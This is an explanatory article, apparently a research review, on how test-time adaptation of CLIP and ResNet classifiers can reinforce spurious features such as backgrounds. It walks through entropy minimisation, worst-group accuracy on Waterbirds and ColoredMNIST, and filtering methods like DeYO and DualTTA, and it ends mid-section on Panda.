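# Test-time adaptation of vision-language models and the risk of adapting to spurious features

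## Vision-language models, adaptation without labels, and spurious features

A vision-language model learns from pairs of images and texts, and can then compare any image with any sentence. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. People use it to sort images into classes it was not specifically trained to recognize. They write a short description of each class and pick the one that fits the image best. Accuracy often falls when the images differ from the training data, for instance because of fog or a poor camera. Test-time adaptation methods aim to correct this while the model is in use, by adjusting it using only the incoming test images, without labels.

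The lack of labels is also the main weakness, because adaptation has to rely on the model's own predictions, which can be based on spurious features. For example, CLIP may classify a gull in a forest as a land bird because of the trees. If adaptation strengthens that prediction, the model depends on the trees even more. In some experiments, adaptation lowered accuracy on images like this.

### How CLIP classifies an image

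CLIP consists of two neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step adjusts the encoders on a batch of pairs so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions. The procedure doesn't indicate which part of an image the caption describes, so if gulls usually appear in front of the sea, the sea helps match image and caption just as feathers do.

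Zero-shot classification reuses the two encoders without further training. The user writes one prompt per class, say "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector $t_c$, and the image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between $v$ and each $t_c$, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities that sum to one:

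$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Radford and colleagues learn the temperature $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07 and capping $1/\tau$ at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) accordingly writes CLIP's score for a class as 100 times the cosine similarity.

That factor has a large effect on CLIP's confidence. In an invented example, a photograph of a gull in a forest has a similarity of 0.24 with the waterbird prompt and 0.26 with the landbird prompt. The scores are then 24 and 26, and the softmax gives landbird a probability of 88%. The starting temperature of 0.07 would give 57%, and no temperature would give 50.5%. The factor therefore turns a small difference in similarity into a confident prediction, so any method that uses CLIP's confidence as a sign of correctness depends on it.

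### What adaptation can change

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, defines test-time adaptation by which data are available and when. A model learns from labelled data with a distribution $p(x_s, y_s)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ the label. It is then applied to test data with a different distribution $p(x_t, y_t)$, for which only the images $x_t$ are available. In the older field of domain adaptation, the unlabelled target images are available during training. In source-free domain adaptation, the developer adapts a trained model to the whole target set before using it. In test-time adaptation, the model is adapted while it makes predictions, using the images that have arrived so far. The definition fits CLIP a little loosely, because CLIP was trained on captions from the web and OpenAI has not released the data. Outsiders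 therefore cannot check which correlations the data contain.

A method can change quite different parts of the system:

- **Normalisation layers.** These layers bring the internal signals of a network to a standard mean and variance, then apply a learned scale and shift. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), which tests ordinary image classifiers on artificially damaged photographs, separates two procedures that are easy to run together. BN-adapt recomputes the mean and variance from the current batch of test images and learns nothing. Tent, a widely used method, does this too, but it also moves the scale and shift parameters so as to make the predictions more confident. Many CLIP models use a kind of normalisation that works within each single image, which leaves only the scale and shift to adapt.
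- **The prompt.** The words around the class name can give way to vectors of the same form, which the method then adjusts. The encoders stay as they are.
- **Cached examples.** The method stores the vectors of earlier test images with the classes that the model predicted for them. A new image that resembles a stored one gets a higher score for that class.
- **Representations.** The method edits the image vector $v$ itself, for example by removing a direction in which it varies for the wrong reasons.

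Another choice is whether changes persist. In episodic adaptation the method starts afresh from the original parameters $\theta_0$ for each image, whereas in online adaptation it carries its changes over. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a loss $L$ that needs no labels, the two updates are

$$\text{episodic: } \theta_t = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla L(x_t;\theta_0) \qquad \text{online: } \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(x_t;\theta_{t-1})$$

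Episodic adaptation discards its updates after each image, so a mistake on one image cannot affect the next, but useful adjustments are lost too. Online adaptation keeps its updates, which can help the model adjust to a new environment over hundreds of images but can also let errors accumulate.

### Entropy, pseudo-labels and the missing teacher

The usual choice for $L$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. *Tent* (2020), the paper that introduced the method of that name, uses Shannon's formula:

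$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the prediction is 50% and 50%. The prediction for the gull in the forest, 88% landbird and 12% waterbird, has an entropy of about 0.37. At 95% and 5% the entropy would be 0.20, and at full certainty zero. Minimising entropy therefore makes the model more confident. The entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already most probable. *Tent* guards against this by minimising the entropy of a whole batch at once, over parameters that all the images share. Methods that adapt to one image at a time often use many views of it, which are cropped or otherwise altered copies.

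A short calculation shows where the push comes from. Let $z$ be the landbird score minus the waterbird score, so that the probability of landbird is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

A step that lowers entropy raises $z$ when $z$ is positive and lowers it when $z$ is negative, so it makes each prediction more confident. The formula does not include the true label. A correct prediction of 88% waterbird would have the same entropy as the wrong prediction of 88% landbird, and to get from the wrong one to the correct one, the model would have to pass through 50%, where entropy is highest.

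Training on pseudo-labels leads to the same result as minimizing entropy, with a slightly different loss. It treats the most probable class, here landbird, as the true label and uses the loss $-\log p_{\text{landbird}}$. Entropy is a softer version of this loss because every class is a target, weighted by its current probability.

Minimising entropy can help when most predictions in a batch are still correct, as they may be for foggy photographs. Because the model uses the same parameters for every image, an update driven by the correct majority can also correct doubtful predictions, provided that the errors do not all push the parameters in the same direction. *Tent* notes that entropy needs no annotations but is still tied to the task, because it is computed from the model's predictions for that task. Many later methods leave out doubtful images to make a helpful update more likely. *A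 Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the model only on images whose entropy lies below a threshold, and lists several alternatives to entropy, such as losses that penalise confusion between classes. All of these methods still rely on the model's own predictions. An entropy threshold helps if confident predictions are mostly correct, but a misleading background can make a prediction both confident and wrong.

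### Spurious features, causal features, and two datasets

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property that correlates with a class in some data but doesn't define it, such as water behind a bird. A causal feature, such as a duck's webbed feet, belongs to the class wherever the class appears. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) model this distinction statistically in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The causal feature, which they call invariant, is a random number with mean $\mu_{inv}\,y$, so its mean always follows the label. The spurious feature has mean $\mu_{spu}\,a$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p_{spu}$ and $-y$ otherwise. In the training data $p_{spu}$ may be close to 1, which makes the spurious feature nearly as informative as the causal one. In new data $p_{spu}$ may be one half, in which case the spurious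 feature carries no information about the label. A minority image is one in which $a$ and $y$ differ.

Most experiments in this field use Waterbirds, a dataset built to have exactly this structure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), which makes four groups of images. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. For validation and testing, they divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because the small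 groups would otherwise have been too small to measure.

A second test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The images are ordinary photographs, not composites, so Sagawa and colleagues could not produce more of the rare group to balance the test set.

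Average accuracy hides what happens in small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. Invented figures for 1,000 images make the difference clear:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 750 | 735 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
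| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The model is correct on 957 images, with an average accuracy of 95.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 40%. Suppose an update then makes it correct on seven more landbirds on land but two fewer waterbirds on land. Anyone who looked only at the average would report an improvement, since it rises to 96.2%, but worst-group accuracy halves to 20%.

Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. A plain mean of the four accuracies in the table is about 76%, twenty points below the average over all images. Sagawa and colleagues use a balanced test set for Waterbirds, so they weight each group by its share of the training data before they average. Their ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained on each dataset in the standard way, reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group on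 CelebA. They raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% by training against the loss of the worst group under strong regularisation, and to 90.5% by adding a correction for group size. This method requires a group label for every training image, and no labels are available at test time.

### Shortcuts that CLIP brings from its pretraining

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on Waterbirds, so the 95% correlation in the training set cannot have influenced it. If it does worse on waterbirds in a forest, the cause must be its pretraining on web images and captions.

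CLIP is less accurate when a bird's background doesn't match its usual habitat. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested an OpenAI CLIP model on all four combinations of bird and background. The model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) found a far larger gap using the bare prompts "A photo of a waterbird" and "A photo of a landbird". Worst-group accuracy was 45.3% for the large CLIP model ViT-L/14, against an average of 84.4%, and 25.8% for the smaller ViT-B/16, against an average of 79.8%. On CelebA, ViT-L/14 reached 72.8% in the worst group and 87.6% on average. Differences in prompts and model versions probably account for much of the difference between the two papers' worst-group Waterbirds results of 70.1% and 45.3%, so comparing CLIP's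 Waterbirds figures across papers requires caution.

Wu and Cai also tested the background directly. They removed the bird, or the hair in CelebA, and had CLIP compare what remained with the two prompts. Across 1,500 randomly chosen images from the two datasets, CLIP tended to favour the same class for the remainder as for the full image. Some correlation is unavoidable, since the full image contains the background, and the shape of the hole may still reveal the type of bird. Even so, the result agrees with the group accuracies.

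Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, such as a puffin onto a bamboo forest, so results on them may not hold for real photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore built a dataset called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran a CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on the "easy" background and 5,926 on the "hard" one. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

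Because this model was used to choose the classes, its average drop of 30 points partly reflects that selection. The drops of other CLIP models are better evidence. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 73.1% to 56.6%, and its ViT-L/14 from 85.4% to 70.3%. Larger models had smaller drops. Among those trained on the LAION-2B collection, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Carefully filtered training data also helped, but more data alone did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues add that ordinary classifiers trained on the ImageNet dataset had smaller drops than CLIP. I would not rely on that comparison, because they selected the photographs for CLIP's failures, not the ImageNet models' failures.

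As an explanation, they prove that contrastive training of a simplified CLIP with linear encoders produces a large error on minority images if the spurious feature almost always agrees with the label in training, is strong enough, and is less noisy than the causal feature. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which each class had a typical background colour 80% of the time. Contrastive fine-tuning gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour.

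Papers disagree about how much of the drop on CounterAnimal is due to backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, and for some strong CLIP models the gap stayed almost unchanged, at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. This is plausible, since a vulture in the sky differs from one in a tree in more than its background. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP withstood spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, and its more serious weaknesses were ambiguous words (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine) and text inside images. The evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds is strongest on Waterbirds, where the background changes but the kind of bird does not. In natural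 photographs, the share of errors caused by backgrounds is uncertain and probably varies a good deal between models.

### Larger models that answer questions

Models such as GPT-4o combine an image encoder with a large language model to produce text answers to questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether these models also use shortcuts. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and it answered 11,225 wrongly. The same model then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one case, an umbrella leads the model to call sunny weather rainy.

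For each remaining question, an image generator produced ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. The resulting dataset, SpuriVerse, contains 124 spurious correlations, each with its original image (the anchor) and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature, for 1,364 questions in all.

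None of the 15 models tested, the newest from spring 2025, did as well on the anchors as random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best reached 37.9%. The anchors were chosen because GPT-4o had got them wrong, so its score of 15.3% was to be expected, and other models may share its errors. The generated pictures are a fairer test, particularly for models that were not used to select the questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of them correctly, compared with 85.5% of randomly drawn questions from the same sources, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 37.4% correctly, compared with 78.8%. The randomly drawn questions may be easier, which would explain part of the gap.

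Telling the models to watch for spurious features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the anchors from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning on generated pictures helped more. It raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 35.2% to 78.4% on anchors whose correlations had not occurred in that training, but lowered it from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models owe part of their usual accuracy to shortcuts. The artificial look of the training pictures may also have contributed to the drop, since fine-tuning on the real anchor images caused no such loss. However, that training raised accuracy on unseen correlations only to 45.6%.

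## Entropy minimisation on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, and the Destroy Your Object filter

The shortcuts described so far exist before any adaptation. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* by Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) examines what adaptation does to them, using ResNets, which are ordinary image classifiers, rather than CLIP. Most of the methods it compares build on Tent, so this section starts with Tent's procedure.

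### How Tent works

For each batch, Tent recomputes the means and variances in the normalisation layers, replacing those stored during training, and adjusts the layers' scales and shifts to lower the entropy of its predictions. It freezes all other parameters, so it adjusts less than 1% of the model. Tent predicts a batch's classes before making the adjustment, so each update affects only later batches. Running the batch through the network again would apply the update to that batch too, but would take more computation.

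The method works well on damaged photographs. *Tent* reports tests on copies of standard image collections with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. On the most severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet had an error rate of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new means and variances alone, and 14.3% with Tent. On damaged images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the error rate was 49.9% with new means and variances alone and 44.0% with Tent.

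The case for using entropy is that predictions with lower entropy on such images were wrong less often. But the method can increase the error rate when most predictions are wrong to begin with. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the digits in photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised that to 79.8%. When a classifier was instead trained on the house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, its error rate started at 18.2%, and one pass of Tent lowered it to 10.0%.

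### Learning only from confident images

If confident predictions are more often right, it makes sense to learn only from those. EATA skips images whose prediction entropy is above a threshold, because updates on high-entropy images can hurt accuracy, a finding Xiao and Snoek mention in their survey. The threshold is 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of classes. With two classes that is 0.28, so EATA only uses an image if the model gives one class a probability of about 92% or more. SAR, a later method, also uses an entropy threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* explains that SAR also looks for parameters around which the entropy changes little.

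The threshold helps on damaged photographs. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 18.0% of severely damaged ImageNet images without adaptation, 43.1% with Tent and 47.8% with EATA.

### Results on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and then adapted it on the balanced test images.

The second dataset, ColoredMNIST, consists of coloured handwritten digits, which a smaller ResNet-18 has to classify as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The shape of the digit is the causal feature. In training, the low digits are green and the high digits red 80% of the time. In the test data, the colour points to the wrong class 90% of the time, so a classifier that used only colour would be right on 10% of the images.

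The table gives accuracy in percent. MEMO makes many altered copies of one image, averages the predictions for them and minimises the entropy of the average. SENTRY checks whether a prediction stays the same under several random alterations. The last row shows the method Lee and colleagues propose.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
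|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.16 | 64.90 | 63.40 | 20.05 |
| Tent | 82.95 | 54.14 | 57.06 | 9.80 |
| EATA | 82.38 | 52.38 | 60.81 | 17.98 |
| SAR | 82.60 | 53.41 | 58.37 | 12.36 |
| MEMO | 82.34 | 50.47 | 63.77 | 6.23 |
| SENTRY | 85.77 | 60.90 | 63.23 | 15.78 |
| Destroy Your Object | 87.42 | 73.92 | 78.24 | 67.39 |

Tent hardly changed average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. On ColoredMNIST, average accuracy fell too, presumably because nine in ten of its test images are minority images. All five existing methods lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. EATA's threshold limited the damage on ColoredMNIST, but on Waterbirds EATA did slightly worse than Tent.

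MEMO resets the model after each test image, so errors cannot accumulate. It still had the lowest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, which suggests that adapting to a single image is enough to do harm.

Part of Tent's drop in accuracy may instead come from replacing the stored means and variances, since the mix of birds and backgrounds in the test batches differs from the training mix. Lee and colleagues did not include a run that only recomputes these statistics, so their table does not show how much each effect contributes.

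Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found this pattern in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. They ran Tent, EATA and SAR on the same two datasets, again with ResNets, and all three methods lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy from 81.81% to 83.63% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 54.99%. A higher average on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method copes with misleading backgrounds. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compares methods on both datasets by average accuracy, which leaves open whether they cope with misleading features.

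To find out why the entropy threshold fails, Lee and colleagues sorted the images in the worst group of Waterbirds by entropy. The quarter with the lowest entropy, where the model was most confident, had the lowest accuracy. They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a prediction. In their examples of very confident predictions, the correct ones depended mainly on the bird and the wrong ones more on the background.

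The worst group on Waterbirds is normally one where the background suggests the wrong class. The more typical the forest behind a waterbird, the more confident the model is likely to be that it sees a landbird. A filter that keeps only confident predictions therefore keeps these images and drops the uncertain ones, which the model classifies correctly more often.

### When learning from an image does harm

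Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical condition for harm, their Proposition 1. It applies to a linear classifier with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The vector $v(x)$ lists the features of an image $x$, and $\theta$ contains the weight of each feature. The score is $a = \theta \cdot v(x)$, and the model predicts $\hat{y} = +1$ if the score is positive and $\hat{y} = -1$ otherwise. With $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step of entropy minimisation changes the weights by

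$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, C\, \hat{y}\, v(x), \qquad C = |a|\,p\,(1-p)$$

So the model adds a multiple of the image's features to its weights if it predicted $+1$, and subtracts it if it predicted $-1$.

Next, they ask what the step does to other images. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average features of the test images that truly belong to class $+1$ and class $-1$. The average scores of the two classes then differ by $\theta \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, and a good classifier keeps this difference large. Lee and colleagues call an image harmful if learning from it makes the difference smaller, which happens when

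$$\hat{y}\, v(x) \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) < 0$$

Entropy does not appear in this condition. Confidence affects only the step size $C$, so even a confident prediction can push the weights in the wrong direction. According to the paper, this happens when the prediction depends mainly on features that went with the class in training but no longer do in the test data. The condition cannot serve as a filter because computing $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ requires the true labels. The proof covers only a single step of a linear model, so it helps explain what happens in a deep network but does not guarantee it.

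An invented example with two features makes the mechanism concrete. Let $+1$ stand for waterbird and $-1$ for landbird. Each image has an object cue $o$ and a background cue $b$, both either $+1$ or $-1$, and the score is

$$z = w_o\, o + w_b\, b, \qquad w_o = 1, \quad w_b = 1.5$$

The background has the greater weight, as it might after training on data in which it almost always agrees with the bird. A waterbird on land has cues $(+1,-1)$ and a score of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the model wrongly predicts a landbird with a probability of 62%. The size of the step is $C = 0.5 \times 0.378 \times 0.622 \approx 0.118$. With a learning rate of 1, the weights change as follows:

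| Image | Cues | Score | Prediction | New $w_o$ | New $w_b$ | $w_b - w_o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land (minority) | $+1, -1$ | $-0.5$ | landbird, 62% | 0.88 | 1.62 | 0.735 |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | $+1, +1$ | $2.5$ | waterbird, 92% | 1.18 | 1.68 | 0.5 |

The last column matters most because the two cues conflict in a minority image, and the model classifies it correctly only if the object has the greater weight. Before adaptation, the background's weight is 0.5 greater than the object's. Adapting to the minority image widens this gap to 0.735. Adapting to a second minority image widens it to 1.06 and raises the probability of the wrong class to 74%. Adapting to the majority image raises both weights equally, so the gap does not change. Landbirds give the same results with the signs reversed.

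Under Proposition 1, the minority image is also harmful if the test set is balanced like that of Waterbirds. The background then averages out, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ is $(2, 0)$, and the condition gives $-2$. For the majority image it gives $+2$. That image counts as beneficial because it moves the average scores of the two classes apart, but it does not help with a waterbird on land. An image can therefore pass the test in Proposition 1 without helping the worst group.

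With the weights swapped, so that the object has a weight of 1.5 and the background a weight of 1, the model classifies the same minority image correctly. The update moves the weights to 1.62 and 0.88, so adaptation now reduces the influence of the background. Entropy minimisation strengthens whichever cue already dominates, which helps when that cue is the object.

Theory also supports the favourable case. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, which proves that self-training can stop a model from using a spurious feature. The proof assumes that the feature no longer correlates with the label in the new data and that the original model is already accurate. Lee and colleagues consider these conditions hard to meet in practice, and their own ResNets evidently didn't meet them.

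### Destroying the object to see what the prediction depends on

Since entropy cannot tell a prediction based on the bird from one based on the forest, Lee and colleagues add a second measurement. Their method, Destroy Your Object (DeYO), cuts the image into a grid of four by four patches and puts the patches back in random order. The bird loses its shape, but the leaves and the water still look like leaves and water up close. DeYO then runs the shuffled image $x'$ through the model and measures how far the probability of the original prediction drops:

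$$\text{PLPD}(x, x') = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x')$$

PLPD stands for pseudo-label probability difference. A large drop in the pseudo-label's probability means the prediction depended on something the shuffling destroyed. If the drop is small or negative, the model can make the same prediction without a recognisable object.

DeYO learns from an image only if its entropy is below one threshold and its PLPD above another. It also gives each remaining image a weight,

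$$\alpha(x) = e^{\,\text{Ent}_0 - \text{Ent}(x)} + e^{\,\text{PLPD}(x,x')}$$

where $\text{Ent}(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction and $\text{Ent}_0$ a constant. Confident predictions and large drops thus count for more. The loss is the entropy times this weight, and as in Tent only the normalisation layers change.

In the two-cue example, suppose shuffling sets the object cue to 0 and leaves the background cue unchanged. For the waterbird on land, the probability of landbird rises from 62% to 82%. The PLPD is about $-0.195$, so the bird had been evidence against the prediction. For the waterbird on water, the probability of waterbird falls from 92% to 82%, a PLPD of about $+0.107$. Any threshold between these two values would reject the harmful image and keep the other.

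Rejecting harmful images would only prevent further damage, though, because the majority image leaves the gap between the weights unchanged. Yet in the experiments, DeYO made the worst group more accurate than before adaptation. The threshold, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.5 for Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, may explain this improvement. With two classes, the probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if the prediction switches to the other class, so neither image in the example would pass.

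Images pass the filter when the object cue outweighs the background cue. For example, a very distinctive waterbird on land might have an object cue of $+4$. Its score is then $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$, so the model correctly predicts a waterbird with 92% probability. After shuffling, the probability falls to 18%, so the PLPD is 0.74. Without the extra weighting, one update on this image moves the object weight from 1 to 1.70 and the background weight from 1.5 to 1.32. With these new weights, the model would also classify the ordinary waterbird on land correctly.

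The threshold experiments on Waterbirds are consistent with this account. With a PLPD threshold of 0, DeYO's worst-group accuracy was only 58.84%, lower than the unadapted model's. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7 all gave between 71% and 75%. The filter therefore had to keep mainly images whose predictions depended strongly on the object, since dropping only those whose predictions became more confident after shuffling wasn't enough.

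### How large the improvement is

DeYO reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.92% on Waterbirds and 67.39% on ColoredMNIST. Every other adaptation method scored below the unadapted model, so the unadapted model is the fair baseline. DeYO beat it by 9.0 points on Waterbirds and 47.3 points on ColoredMNIST. On ColoredMNIST, DeYO was the only method whose worst-group accuracy was better than guessing.

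The paper instead emphasises improvements in average accuracy of 17.43 points on ColoredMNIST and 4.47 on Waterbirds over the "second best results". Its tables show that these figures compare DeYO with EATA and Tent, but the second-best averages belong to MEMO on ColoredMNIST and SENTRY on Waterbirds, so the correct margins are 14.47 and 1.65 points. The error overstates the average gains but does not affect the worst-group results, which matter more here.

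DeYO also had a learning rate five times higher on Waterbirds, because its filter leaves few images to learn from. A separate series of runs shows that the choice of images still matters a good deal. Tent scored 55.29%. Adding only an entropy threshold gave 54.87%, while adding only a PLPD threshold gave 66.58%. (Lee and colleagues label these figures as averages, but they match the worst-group accuracies elsewhere in the paper.) The complete method reached 73.14%, and removing its entropy threshold raised that to 75.95%. On ColoredMNIST, they had switched the entropy threshold off from the start. The threshold appears to lower accuracy even within DeYO when there is a strong shortcut.

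DeYO takes little extra time. To process 50,000 noisy ImageNet images, the unadapted ResNet-50 took 72 seconds, Tent 86 and DeYO 114. MEMO took more than eight hours.

The adapted model still misclassified about a quarter of the worst group on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues reached 90.5% accuracy on that group by training with group labels. The set-ups differ, but adaptation without labels leaves much of the problem unsolved.

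### When shape is not the causal feature

DeYO relies on the assumption that shuffling removes the causal feature and leaves the spurious one. To test how much the result depends on destroying the object, Lee and colleagues ranked the images in the worst group by different measures of reliability and recorded the error rate as they kept larger shares of each ranking. Averaged over all shares, the error rate was 56.3% for entropy and 14.8% for PLPD with shuffled patches. Covering the centre of the image did about as well, at 13.8%, which makes sense because the birds in Waterbirds sit in the middle. With alterations that keep the object intact, the error rate was 35.6%.

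A random order would give about 35%, the group's overall error rate. Entropy therefore did worse than chance, and altering the image without destroying the object did no better than chance.

These results support the method on two datasets that fit its assumption, since a digit is defined by its shape rather than its colour, and the birds were cut out and pasted onto scenery. CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, would be a harder test. Shuffling patches destroys the shape of the face but largely preserves hair colour. A prediction based on the face would therefore have a high PLPD and one based on hair a low PLPD, so DeYO might select the images on which the model uses the shortcut. This is an inference from how the filter works, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

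The same problem arises whenever the shortcut has a shape of its own. If a model labels sunny weather as rainy because of an umbrella, shuffling the image makes the umbrella unrecognisable, and the filter would wrongly count a large drop in probability in the prediction's favour.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If a model correctly recognises an object by a small local detail, that detail may survive within a patch, in which case DeYO discards a useful image. Nguyen and colleagues note that texture and fine detail matter in datasets such as Office-Home, which contains everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. In their tests on Office-Home, DeYO averaged 59.08%, compared with 59.14% for the unadapted ResNet-50 and 61.08% for plain Tent. These results show that the filter can remove the benefit of adaptation, though they don't prove that the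 shape assumption was at fault.

### Images that the filter leaves out

Another weakness is that DeYO predicts a class before deciding whether to learn from the image, and does not revise the prediction if the image fails the test. Suppose a gull in a forest arrives early in the stream and the model calls it a landbird. The low PLPD is a sign that the prediction depends on the trees, but DeYO uses it only to keep the image from updating the model, so the gull remains misclassified. Updates on other images may help with later gulls, but the first images in the stream get no benefit.

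Nguyen and colleagues try to get more out of such images with a method called DualTTA. It makes two altered versions of each image. One has shuffled patches, as in DeYO. For the other, DualTTA adds random noise to the mean and spread of the signals in an early layer of the network, which changes properties such as colour and contrast but should leave the content recognisable. It then sorts the images:

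- If the probability of the prediction drops a lot after shuffling but not after the change of style, the prediction is "likely correct", and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
- If the probability drops a lot after the change of style but not after shuffling, the prediction is "likely incorrect", and DualTTA raises its entropy.

The method ignores all other images. It multiplies the second group's entropy by 0.5 and subtracts the result from the loss, so the "incorrect" images count for less.

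In the two-cue example, suppose DualTTA flags the waterbird on land as likely incorrect. It then raises entropy instead of lowering it, with an update half as strong. The weights move from 1 and 1.5 to about 1.06 and 1.44, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.38. But raising entropy can only bring the prediction to 50%, where the update falls to zero. To classify the bird correctly, the model still has to learn from other images.

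On ColoredMNIST, DualTTA reached 68.82% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 65.59% for DeYO in the same experiments. On Waterbirds, the figures were 72.53% and 71.98%. The average gains were 4.14 and 1.27 points in the results table, but 4.54 and 1.37 in the paper's text. The half-point gain in the worst group on Waterbirds is weak evidence of an improvement because the paper gives no measure of variation between runs for these datasets.

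The larger gain on ColoredMNIST is plausible, because a change of style alters colours, which are the shortcut in that dataset. The shortcut in Waterbirds is the background, and a forest is still recognisable when its colours change. Raising entropy contributed only part of the gain, since DualTTA's average on ColoredMNIST fell from 82.12% to 80.65% without it. DualTTA also sorted some predictions wrongly. On ImageNet images with one kind of noise, 29% of the "likely correct" predictions were wrong, and 18% of the "likely incorrect" ones were right.

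The original objection also applies to DualTTA, which updates the model after predicting, so its answer for the gull in the forest stays wrong.

### Negative augmentation for CLIP

All the results on misleading colours and backgrounds in this section come from ResNets. In *Panda*, Deng, Bao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of destroying the object to CLIP and use it to change the image vector directly. They call this negative augmentation because it deliberately removes the images' content.

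Panda cuts all the images in a batch into patches, mixes them, and assembles new pictures from the mixture, one for every ten originals. Patches from different photographs end up side by side, so no object remains, but damage such as noise or blur is still present. The image encoder turns these pictures into vectors, and Panda subtracts their average $\bar{n}$ from the vector $v_i$ of each original image:

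$$d_i = v_i - \beta\, \bar{n}$$

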